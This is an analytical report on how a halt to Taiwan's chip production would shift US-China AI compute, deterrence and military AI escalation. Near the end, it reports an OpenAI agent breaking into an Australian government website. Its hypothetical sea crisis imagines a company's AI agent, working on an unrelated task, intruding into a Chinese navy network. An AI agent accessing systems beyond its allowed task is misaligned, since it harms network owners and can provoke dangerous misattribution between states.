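The percentages so far describe the chips that each side adds in a year. A cut-off would stop most of the American additions, but the chips already installed would keep running. They could work for years, since a large majority of them were shipped in the last two years, as Epoch AI points out.

Each side's stock of AI chips has to be estimated from several figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. Nvidia will add about 23 million in 2026 and Huawei 0.9 million. Google's chips added about 3 million in the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These additions bring the total to about 47 million.

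Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If those shares hold, the United States would end 2026 with about 34 million H100-equivalents and China with 4.7 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1, which is a little below Parrack's estimate of 9 to 1.

Suppose that all production in Taiwan stops at the end of 2026 and does not restart for five years. China no longer gets foreign chips, and its own production follows one of two paths:

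- **Slow growth:** China adds 1 million H100-equivalents a year, close to what Epoch AI expects of Huawei in 2028.
- **Fast growth:** China adds 1 million in each of the first two years, 4 million in the third and 15 million in each of the last two. The last figure is the middle of Epoch AI's range for Huawei in 2030 if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold.

How much the American side can add depends on Arizona. Without Arizona, it adds nothing. With Arizona at its present share, it adds 0.8 million a year, or 3 percent of the world's additions in 2026. If the government switches Arizona to AI chips, the American side still adds 0.8 million a year for two years, while companies build packaging plants, and then 10 million a year. The 10 million figure is a guess, and is less than half of Nvidia's current output.

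The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have as China. The first row is a baseline with no cut-off. It assumes that Nvidia's output rises to 100 million in 2028 and then stays there, and that 72 percent of it goes to the United States.

| American supply | 1 year | 3 years, slow Chinese growth | 3 years, fast Chinese growth | 5 years, slow Chinese growth | 5 years, fast Chinese growth |
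|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 12 | 28 | 20 | 37 | 8.8 |
| Cut-off, no Arizona | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Cut-off, Arizona at present share | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Cut-off, Arizona switched to AI chips | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |

A year after the cut-off, the United States would still have about six times as much compute as China. After three years it would have at least three times as much, even with no new chips. China would overtake the United States within five years only if Chinese production grew very fast and Arizona's chip plants contributed little.

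The bigger effect is on growth. In this example, the United States would have about 357 million H100-equivalents after five years if there were no cut-off, but 34 million without chips from Taiwan or Arizona. That is a loss of more than nine-tenths, though the United States would still have more compute than a slow-growing China.

Several simplifications affect these numbers:

- The starting total leaves out Amazon's and AMD's additions in 2026 and half a year of Google's. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia at no more than two thirds of installed capacity, so the true total is probably higher. A larger starting stock would make the ratio fall more slowly.
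- Other Chinese chipmakers would add to Huawei's output, although they compete with it for the same memory. If they doubled China's slow path, the five-year ratio without Arizona would be 2.3 instead of 3.5.
- Chips fail. If a tenth of all chips stopped working each year, the same ratio would be 2.9, because the United States would have no replacements.
- The row with no cut-off gives China no foreign chips, so it overstates how fast the American lead would grow. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

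A later cut-off could achieve less, even if Arizona falls behind schedule, because the American stock of chips would be larger. If Taiwan's plants stopped at the end of 2028 instead, the United States would already have about 141 million H100-equivalents, and China would need around nine years at 15 million a year to match that.

### How much compute matters if algorithms drive progress

A lead in compute is worth less if progress comes mainly from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run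 it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

China already has enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about a fifth of its peak, 100,000 of them would finish in a month. That many chips would be about 2 percent of China's stock in the example above. Putting enough of them in one place is harder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

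But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and a final training run uses only part of a laboratory's compute. Anthropic's policy paper similarly describes algorithmic improvements as a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. Anthropic lobbies for export controls and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

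However, Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research only 1.9 times as fast implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Parrack was comparing laboratories, so this rule is only a rough guide for whole countries. Under it, an American compute lead of 7.2 to 1 would make American research about 2.7 times as fast as China's, and a lead of 3.5 to 1 would make it 1.9 times as fast. After five years without Taiwan or Arizona, the United States would then lose about half its advantage in research speed if China grew slowly, and all of it if China grew fast.

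Better algorithms would also reduce the harm to people who use AI. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop came from better chips, and a cut-off would end those gains. The other improvements would still let companies do more each year with the chips they have. Chinese companies would benefit too, especially if they could still copy American methods. The United States could therefore run several times as many AI systems at once as China only while its lead in compute lasted.

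### If war comes before AGI

Most forecasts of AI progress leave out the possibility of a war that stops Taiwan's chip production. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they should include it. AI forecasters who do imagine a conflict over Taiwan usually assume it would be about AI. The essay's author, who claims no expertise on China, thinks there is a decent chance that one starts for other reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously.

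The argument relies on forecasts of when China might invade Taiwan and when superintelligence might arrive. When the author wrote, the prediction market Manifold gave about a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. These figures probably exclude blockades. The author thought 22 percent was a bit high and had bet accordingly. Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s. If superintelligence arrives later, there are more years in which a war could happen first.

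A war would almost certainly slow AI everywhere by cutting the supply of compute, but estimates of the delay vary widely. One estimate, from a report the essay cites, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another, from a separate discussion, is that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, though a commenter replied that this forecast dated from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona plant was running.

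The author is unsure who would come out ahead, but thinks the United States might keep much of its advantage, because China would lose the foreign chips it buys and smuggles. The stock-and-flow example supports this for the first few years. If the 20-month estimate is right, the American lead would fall only from 7.2 to about 5.3 before new supply arrived.

Some of the essay's scenarios would be better for China than the destruction of the plants. In a settlement after a blockade, the United States might loosen export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology, particularly if American leaders did not think AGI was near and saw the deal as a way to open a market. Leaders might instead start taking AGI seriously during a war. In that case, the author expects attacks on chip plants and data centres, and little room for safety research or coordination.

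Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, objected that the essay was misleading about his group's views. The author changed the text to say "some of the forecasters" and accepted that their models still gave a substantial chance of superintelligence before 2030. Anyone confident that superintelligence will arrive that early has less reason to worry that a war will happen first.

Another commenter feared that an invasion would bring the two countries' compute close to equal, so that neither would dare to slow down even if its AI proved unsafe. In the example, that takes about five years and requires fast Chinese growth, so the danger would arise only in a long cut-off. The commenter also worried that a war would make an international agreement on AI much harder to reach, and that problem would begin on the first day.

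### The wider economic loss

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. It also modelled a year-long blockade.

| Loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
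| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The figure for Taiwan's economic loss in a war is an assumption based on other modern conflicts. The other losses are estimated with models that combine chip shortages, lost trade and a shock to financial markets. In the models, factories that use chips cut production in proportion to the fall in chip supply, because one missing part can stop a whole production line. In the war scenario, American trade with China falls to zero and China stops exporting its own chips, but the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither country strikes the other's homeland and nobody uses nuclear weapons.

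The true cost could be lower if companies had stockpiled chips. It could also be much higher, since the world would lose more than 15 percent of its output if all production that depends on chips stopped. The American figure leaves out China's likely ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, and it may understate a collapse in share prices and investment that rest on optimism about AI. Such a collapse would directly affect AI research, because American companies pay for their data centres with investors' money. The blockade estimate is too high, since Bloomberg Economics expects that either side would end a real blockade well within a year.

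China loses more than the United States in both cases. Epoch AI modeled how chips move through each economy and found China 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, by contrast, concludes that Taiwan's dominance of chipmaking could give China an asymmetric advantage. It stresses how few good options the United States would have once the supply had stopped. The United States could therefore lose less than China and still be less able to cope with the loss.

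The United States would lose more AI computing power than China from the start. In the first year, it would not get tens of millions of H100-equivalents that it otherwise would have, compared with perhaps one or two million for China. American AI progress would slow immediately, but the American lead in compute would last at least three years, and probably more than five. China's economic losses would begin within weeks, as factories ran out of chips. A Chinese government that stopped the plants to win the AI contest would therefore suffer most of the harm years before it could expect the benefit.

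## How reliance on Taiwan affects American willingness to fight

If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, the United States would lose far more AI computing power than China. American leaders therefore have a strong reason to prevent a war over the island. They could promise to fight, make concessions to Beijing, or move chip production somewhere safer. America's need for Taiwan's chips helps deter an attack only if Chinese leaders expect the United States to fight for the chips.

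### The American stake in Taiwan

Sherry Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance mainly for Washington, because Beijing would want the island even if it brought no economic benefit. She expects American policymakers to find it increasingly hard to keep the AI competition separate from the dispute over the island. She recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability in the strait, both at home and with Beijing.

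Alexander Benard, an investor, and Feith, a former White House technology official, warned Trump on the eve of his May summit with Xi not to treat Taiwan as one more item to trade alongside tariffs and rare earths, because "Taiwan's autonomy is a prerequisite for U.S. AI dominance" (*Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). They argue that the Arizona plants cannot replace Taiwan even within a decade, because subsidies cannot quickly buy the experience of its dense cluster of chipmakers, packagers, testers and suppliers. They add that China could benefit from controlling Taiwan's plants without running them well, since the mere prospect of it choosing whom to supply would give it power over American companies.

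The article says that the United States cannot allow its main rival to control this industry, but it does not say that the country should go to war to prevent that. Specialists disagree about whether Taiwan matters enough to fight over. *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality* (Hass and Blanchette, 2026) reports on a series of workshops where participants discussed whether the island's autonomy is a vital American interest or merely an important one. Kavanagh (2026), in a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, argues that preparing to defend Taiwan would require large increases in military spending, which are politically unlikely and which China could match. The brief sets a demanding test, under which these costs and risks could be justified if Taiwan's autonomy were of "existential importance" to American security and prosperity.

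AI strengthens the argument about prosperity more than the one about security, because a long halt in Taiwan's chip production would stop most of the growth in American compute, but the United States would probably stay ahead of China for years.

Reliance on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a better reason to threaten intervention than to carry out the threat, and Chinese planners can work this out. The United States needs the plants to keep running, and a war would probably stop them. If an invasion wrecked them, production would take years to recover even if American forces intervened. In a blockade the plants might survive, but a deal with Beijing could restore supplies faster than a naval battle.

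### Deterrence or provocation

A higher American stake in Taiwan could make American intervention more believable, which would make an attack less attractive to Beijing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a version of this argument, in which a larger role for Taiwan in AI would make coercion riskier and encourage allies to defend the island. But a higher stake could also lead Washington to tighten its ties with Taiwan until Beijing concludes that the separation is becoming permanent, which would make waiting less attractive.

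A simple comparison shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose that attacking is worth V to Beijing if the United States stays out, and L less if it fights. Beijing puts the chance that it fights at r. Waiting is worth W, which includes the hope of peaceful unification later. Beijing prefers to wait as long as

W > V − rL.

If the higher stake raises r by Δr and closer ties lower W by ΔW, an attack becomes less attractive relative to waiting only if Δr × L is greater than ΔW. For example, if L is 10 and r rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the value of attacking falls by 2. Attacking then becomes less attractive relative to waiting if closer ties lower the value of waiting by 1, but more attractive if they lower it by 3.

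Deterrence is therefore likely to outweigh provocation if Beijing currently doubts that the United States would fight, but believes that chips would persuade a president to do so and that American forces could make a difference. If Beijing already puts the probability that the United States would fight (r) at 0.9, that probability can rise by no more than 0.1, and even a small provocation could cancel the benefit.

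New American ties with Taiwan are likely to provoke China more than they deter it if they are visible and hard to reverse, such as a formal defence guarantee or a large American force on the island. A Brookings brief argues for the smaller step of making it clearer whether the United States would intervene, on the grounds that a fragile partnership with China has given way to open rivalry. But strategic ambiguity is meant to reassure Beijing as well as deter it, as the Atlantic Council explains. A clearer promise would help deter Beijing, but would help reassure it only if Washington also made clear that it would not support Taiwanese independence.

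American governments have traditionally said they could accept any settlement that the two sides reached peacefully. The argument from AI makes that reassurance harder to give, because if the United States cannot let a rival control Taiwan's chip plants, it has a reason to oppose even a unification that Taiwan's voters freely chose. Chinese leaders who read Benard and Feith literally might conclude that they will never gain Taiwan by waiting. Hsiao's business case for stability carries less of this risk, because it gives Washington an interest in peace without requiring permanent separation.

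### Taiwanese fears of abandonment

Benard and Feith say that Taiwan's autonomy will be indispensable until the United States can reproduce the island's chip industry. Many Taiwanese worry about what happens after that, because if Americans would defend Taiwan for its chip plants, each plant that opens in Arizona gives them less reason to do so.

In a September 2025 interview, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking capacity to the United States. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice-premier and chief negotiator in the two sides' trade talks, replied that her team had never promised a 50-50 split and would not agree to one. Asia Times linked her answer to the widespread belief in Taiwan that the world's reliance on its chips helps protect it.

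Some Taiwanese think it is a mistake to rely on chips for protection at all. *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"* (2025), an opinion article in the Taipei Times, raises the possibility that another technology could make Taiwan's chips obsolete, even if the plants stayed in Taiwan. It also argues that the industry's wealth has widened inequality and created resentment that an enemy can exploit.

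The usual reply to the fear that the United States will abandon Taiwan is that American interests there do not depend on chips. Templeman and Mastro, in *Deepening US-Taiwan Cooperation through Semiconductors*, argue that these interests are much older than the island's leading chip companies and will outlast any supply chain. Taiwan lies between Japan and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, and Chinese bases there would give China's navy easier access to the open Pacific. Swaine (2025), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, acknowledges that the United States could lose its allies' confidence if it stepped back from Taiwan. Beijing might also take this as a sign of a wider American withdrawal from Asia and act more aggressively.

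The United States sent carriers near Taiwan in 1996, long before anyone trained large AI models on Taiwanese chips, which is some evidence that it has other reasons to defend the island. But Taiwan's location didn't stop Washington from ending their defence treaty years earlier. Geography and alliances give the United States a lasting reason to care about Taiwan, but they don't determine how much a particular president will risk for it.

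Chip plants in Arizona might make Americans more willing to help defend Taiwan. In two survey experiments, *Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025) found that support for defending a country increased when it built advanced chip plants in the United States. The paper suggests that respondents cared about fairness and partnership as well as strategic interests. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* similarly expects joint production to deepen American interest in Taiwan's security. If the Arizona plants do reduce Taiwan's leverage, as Taiwanese fear, they would do so gradually, since they will make only a small share of the most advanced chips for years.

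Moving plants is therefore unlikely to make the United States suddenly abandon Taiwan. The fear of abandonment still matters, because people who do not expect American help may be less willing to pay for defence or to fight. Polls by a government-funded institute in Taiwan have found for five years that about half of the public expects the United States to send soldiers if China invades, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). America's growing need for AI chips has not noticeably raised that share. *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US* (Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which self-reliance was the most popular way to keep Taiwan safe, and goodwill towards Beijing ranked ahead of defence ties with the United States.

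### What Trump and Xi said about Taiwan in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Trump had a chance at these meetings to say whether AI had made Taiwan a vital American interest.

In May, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if anyone mishandled it. Trump later said he had discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi. This worried Taipei, because in 1982 the United States had assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) complained that Trump belittled Taiwan before, during and after the summit and kept insisting that it "stole our chip industry". Trump seems to see dependence on Taiwan as a loss to reverse as much as an interest to defend.

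*Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) calls the result "unstrategic ambiguity", or uncertainty that serves no purpose. But it also advises against reading major change into passing events.

At the September summit, Xi asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence. Trump said afterwards that they "didn't spend a lot of time talking about Taiwan" and that Xi "understands very much how I feel", but did not say what his view was. Chew reports that the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, said the United States had made clear that its position had not changed. He also pointed out that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had met the Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers before Xi's visit, and that they had supported peace in the strait and opposed coercion, according to IANS's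 *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the United States "must keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence" in the relationship. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) takes these words from the Chinese state news agency, which also listed AI among the areas where Xi wanted to cooperate. If the translation is accurate, "keep" suggests that Beijing was fairly content with American conduct, which would be unlikely if the United States were visibly strengthening its commitment to Taiwan.

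### The delayed arms package

Trump's words may be a poor guide to American policy, so arms sales are a useful second test. A proposed $14 billion package includes missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons. ABC News reports that Congress approved it in January 2026 and that it has been waiting for the president's final approval since then. But Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reported in August that the Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected Trump to submit it to Congress soon. Both accounts could be right, because leading members of Congress usually review a sale informally before the president formally notifies Congress.

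Benard and Feith had urged Trump not to use Taiwan in bargaining with Beijing, but he has said that the arms deal could serve as a "negotiating chip." In June he told reporters that he was still looking at the deal and would discuss it with Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te (*Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*, Taipei Times, 2026). The deal was still stalled in mid-November.

Other military cooperation continued. An $11 billion package the United States approved at the end of 2025 is going ahead, and five long-delayed F-16V fighters reached Taiwan in October and November 2026. The American representative office in Taipei also published a photograph of the American and Taiwanese coast guards on joint patrol, although Washington rarely acknowledges direct defence cooperation with the island. Experts told the Associated Press that, apart from the rhetoric, they thought relations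 remained strong.

Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence specialist, blames the delays on manufacturing rather than politics, since American forces are using some of the same missiles in the war with Iran. Limited production can explain late deliveries from the backlog of almost $30 billion in American orders. It is a weaker explanation for the delay to the $14 billion package, because a president can approve a sale years before factories deliver the weapons.

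### American opinion on defending Taiwan

Taiwan's chip production seems to be one of several reasons Americans find persuasive for defending it, and no more persuasive than the others. In a 2025 survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute, which favours a strong military, 71 percent said that Taiwan's role as a chip producer made them more likely to support defending it, according to Taipei Times (2025). Seventy percent said the same about protecting other allies, and 70 percent about showing adversaries that the United States stands up for its friends.

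Support for sending troops has fallen while American reliance on Taiwan's AI chips has grown. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that in July 2026, 38 percent of Americans favoured using US troops if China invaded Taiwan, down from 52 percent in 2021. The share who saw China's territorial ambitions as a critical threat also fell, from 52 percent in 2022 to 41 percent. Earlier, the Global Taiwan Institute (2025) found that American opinion had become more favourable to Taiwan since 2020 as views of China worsened. Attitudes to Taiwan therefore seem to follow feelings about China more closely than they follow the need for chips.

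The Reagan Institute's surveys find more support, but also a decline. In late 2025, 60 percent of respondents would have committed American forces, and more than three-quarters said it was important for the US military to defend Taiwan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025). In the *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted just after the November midterm elections, seven in ten said it was important. Support for sending Taiwan military equipment also fell. It is easier to say that Taiwan's defence is important than to support a war, which may explain much of the difference from Kafura's 38 percent.

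The experiments by Lin and colleagues offer better evidence about cause and effect, because they varied whether a country was a democracy and whether it made advanced chips. Democracy increased support for intervention more consistently. Advanced chip production increased support significantly during a severe global chip shortage, but less once supplies had stabilised. A Chinese blockade would create such a shortage, so peacetime polls may understate how much Americans would care about chips in a crisis. But the respondents were not facing a war with a nuclear power, and a shortage might also increase support for a quick deal with Beijing.

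### Has policy moved as the argument predicts?

The American commitment to Taiwan did not become firmer in 2026 as the AI industry grew, at least in public. Trump said little about the island, held back a large arms package and talked about using it in negotiations. A firmer commitment would be expected if reliance on Taiwan made the United States more willing to fight.

Washington treated its dependence on Taiwan as a weakness to reduce, mainly through industrial policy. It pressed TSMC to build in Arizona and tightened its chip rules against China. In January, with Taiwan's support, it launched the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement on semiconductor supply chains. Fourteen countries had signed by April, according to the Stimson Center. None of these measures commits the United States to defend Taiwan.

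One year under one president is limited evidence. Trump might have offered Beijing more if the United States had not needed Taiwan's chips, and no public record would show the concessions he decided against. A later president could also agree with Benard and Feith. Since strategic ambiguity leaves any decision to intervene until a crisis, officials may have privately become more willing to fight.

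But a private change of mind would do little to deter Beijing. On the public evidence, Chinese leaders had little reason in 2026 to raise their estimate of r, the chance that the United States would fight. They also had little new reason to think that Washington was making Taiwan's separation permanent, although they might have seen the joint coast guard patrols and the steady arrival of fighters as signs that it was.

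## Military AI and escalation in a Taiwan crisis

AI could also make war over Taiwan more or less likely for reasons unrelated to chips. It could change which side would win, mislead either side about its chances, and leave leaders less time to think once a crisis begins.

### How the three armed forces use AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its programme for using AI throughout its operations "intelligentization". Its most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*.

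*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to track ships by combining data from many sensors, recognise submarines from sonar, guide torpedoes and pick out camouflaged soldiers. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the requests were for systems to counter American strengths, especially at sea and in space.

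Most of the PLA's procurement requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. None is for a major weapons system, and the requests do not show what the PLA has in service. Some hardware is further along. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

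The United States already has the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and track targets in large amounts of sensor data. Language models can also draft courses of action, the alternative plans that staff officers present to a commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) discusses this use and mentions the US military's integration of Claude, Anthropic's model.

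Taiwan is well behind both the United States and China in military AI. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, write that its armed forces are only beginning to adopt AI. The defence ministry recently opened an AI office, which works on applications such as image recognition and cyber defence. But Taiwanese defence experts complain that the ministry has set no common technical standards, so the services may build incompatible systems. That would also make it harder to share data with American forces during a war.

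### Does AI favour attack or defence across the strait?

A RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), breaks warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

AI makes quantity more valuable because one operator can direct many drones. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a study's example of 950 cheap drones beating a smaller number of better ones. The reasoning comes from Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with three times as many drones wins unless each enemy drone is more than nine times as effective. The law assumes that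 every drone can find and hit any opponent, which is rarely true in battle.

Cheap drones suit Taiwan because an invasion fleet would have to come within their range. They also suit China, which could launch them from its own coast. They suit the United States least, since its forces would have to bring them from Japan, the Philippines or Guam.

By improving detection, AI may make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan harder and a blockade easier. Better detection hurts whichever side has more to expose. In an invasion, that is probably China, because its troopships would have to cross open water. But American submarines are among the greatest threats to those ships, and if AI helped the PLA find the submarines, China could gain more from detection than it lost. In a blockade, the exposed ships are the merchant vessels trying to reach Taiwan, and China would be searching for them close to home.

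AI helps both attackers and defenders in cyber operations, but CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that it may help attackers more. Defenders have to secure a whole network, while an attacker needs only one way in. CNAS also notes that the best models are getting more expensive to run, which would matter most to a defender with a large network to check. Whichever side attacked the other's networks first could gain an advantage in the first hours of a war, even if crossing the strait had become more dangerous.

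### Would an American lead deter an invasion or hasten one?

Supporters of a larger American lead in AI expect it to deter China, while critics fear that Beijing would attack before the United States achieved it. Both could be right at different times. In the earlier comparison, Beijing waits as long as W > V − rL. While Beijing only expects the lead, W, the value of waiting, falls because a later attack would be more likely to fail, and this strengthens the case for attacking now. Once the lead is in service, it raises L, Beijing's loss if the United States fights, which makes attacking less attractive.

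Suppose that an unresisted attack is worth 8 to Beijing (V), the chance that the United States fights is 0.5 (r), the loss from fighting it is 10 (L), and waiting is worth 4 (W). Attacking is worth 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3, so Beijing waits. If Beijing learns that American forces will have a large advantage in two years, W might fall to 2, which makes attacking now the better choice. Once the advantage arrives and raises L to 14, attacking is worth only 1 and Beijing waits again. The dangerous period begins when Beijing sees the advantage coming and ends when American forces can use it.

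This period is dangerous only if the expected change is large and fairly sudden, as in Powell's condition for preventive war. A lead of a few months in AI models is unlikely to shift the odds of victory that far or that fast, because armed forces have to buy equipment, connect it and train people to use it. The PLA's goal of catching up by mid-century suggests that its planners expect a long contest.

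Deterrence also requires Beijing to know about the American lead. Beijing can see drones and ships, but the American advantage may be greatest in cyber operations, where the best American models did far better than China's Kimi K3 in government tests. The United States cannot show China exactly which systems it could break into, because China would then fix the flaws. An advantage kept secret for this reason might help the United States win a war, but it would not deter China from starting one.

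A lead in military AI could also tempt a country to start a war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* compares this danger to Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914, which convinced German leaders that they could defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. AI could suggest a similar shortcut, such as a quick strike on the enemy's leadership. In a Taiwan crisis, the most worrying possibility is that the Chinese government wrongly believes its new systems would make an invasion short.

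### Both sides may expect to win

Two governments can disagree somewhat about who would win a war and still reach a deal, because both would avoid the war's destruction. Suppose war would cause each side losses equal to a fifth of the value of what is in dispute. No deal can then satisfy both if their estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than 140 percent. They could still agree if each put its chances at 60 percent, but not if each put them at 75 percent.

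AI could widen this disagreement in ways that would be hard to correct with satellites and spies. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might compromise one side's forces before a confrontation without that side knowing. Its leaders would then count on ships and missiles that might not work. The other side could not reveal the compromise to make them back down without losing the advantage it gave.

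Commanders can also misjudge their own equipment. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* describes periods in which people trust a new technology too much and others in which they trust it too little. Too much trust may lead commanders to accept a confrontation they should avoid, and too little may lead them to ignore a correct warning. Neither Chinese nor American forces have used their current systems against an equal opponent, so both have little evidence to correct these errors.

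The PLA has requested software that predicts political tensions and other events from news, social media and business data. Probasco and colleagues warn that reliance on such tools could complicate signalling. If an American president sends a carrier as a warning, or keeps one away to show restraint, the PLA may misread the message because it relies on a model's analysis. The PLA has also requested software to create deepfakes, and its opponents could insert false material into the data its own models use.

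### Less time to decide

AI can speed up military decisions by letting weapons respond automatically, or by producing warnings and plans so quickly that commanders feel they must act on them. Paul Scharre, a vice president at CNAS and a former US Army Ranger, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that war may eventually move faster than people can think. He expects the pressure for speed to push people out of decisions, but he expects this to take decades.

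Some military decisions already have to be made within minutes. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in two minutes. A ship's crew can handle one such drone, but against 50 it may have to let the ship's defences fire automatically. RAND advises American forces to rely more on "mission command", in which junior officers act on a general intention without waiting for orders. This would also move some decisions away from the capital. Units could keep fighting more easily after losing contact with headquarters, but more people could start a larger fight by mistake.

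National leaders usually have more time to decide, and a president does not have to respond to the sinking of a small boat within two minutes. Automation therefore threatens to shorten that time mainly when the first exchange of fire seems to be the start of a larger attack, because leaders could lose the forces they would need to respond if they waited.

### Could an AI agent's intrusion look like a state attack?

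In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The break-in became public in September, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert argues that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions without a political decision.

Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. China would have more reason to suspect one if an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese military network. Investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to a data centre in the United States and still be wrong about who ordered it. American officials would deny responsibility even if they were responsible, so their denial would prove little. The company could hand over its records of the agent's actions, but Beijing might suspect it of forging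 them. Washington would have the same doubts if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American network.

An intrusion alone is unlikely to start a war. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered energy, water and transport networks in the United States, and the two countries did not fight over it. An intrusion is more dangerous if it comes during a military crisis and affects a system that one side needs for warning or command. A state could also attack deliberately and blame a malfunctioning model, a new excuse that would be harder to dismiss after a few real accidents with rogue agents.

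### An incident at sea

A hypothetical crisis shows how these dangers could combine.

1. China's coast guard begins inspecting ships bound for Taiwan. Chinese planners believe that their software can track every American warship nearby, while American planners believe that their decoys have defeated it. Each side is more willing to risk a confrontation because it has misjudged their relative strength.
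2. An American destroyer escorts a gas tanker towards Taiwan. Dozens of fishing boats from China's maritime militia surround the two ships, and a swarm of small drones approaches. With two minutes to respond, the captain switches the ship's defences to automatic. This is the first loss of decision time.
3. The defences shoot down several drones but also hit a militia boat, killing six people. The Chinese side can see the deaths but not whether an American officer intended them.
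4. A fake recording of an American admiral ordering the shot spreads online. A Chinese forecasting model takes in the recording and thousands of angry posts, and raises its estimate of an imminent American attack. Misjudgement now concerns American intentions as well as American strength.
5. That night, an American company's AI agent breaks into a computer network that the Chinese navy uses for supplies. The agent was working on an unrelated task, but Chinese investigators take the intrusion for preparation for war.
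6. PLA commanders ask permission to strike American satellites and communications. Their doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by hitting such targets, and they fear losing their own first. Leaders in Beijing believe that they have hours to decide.

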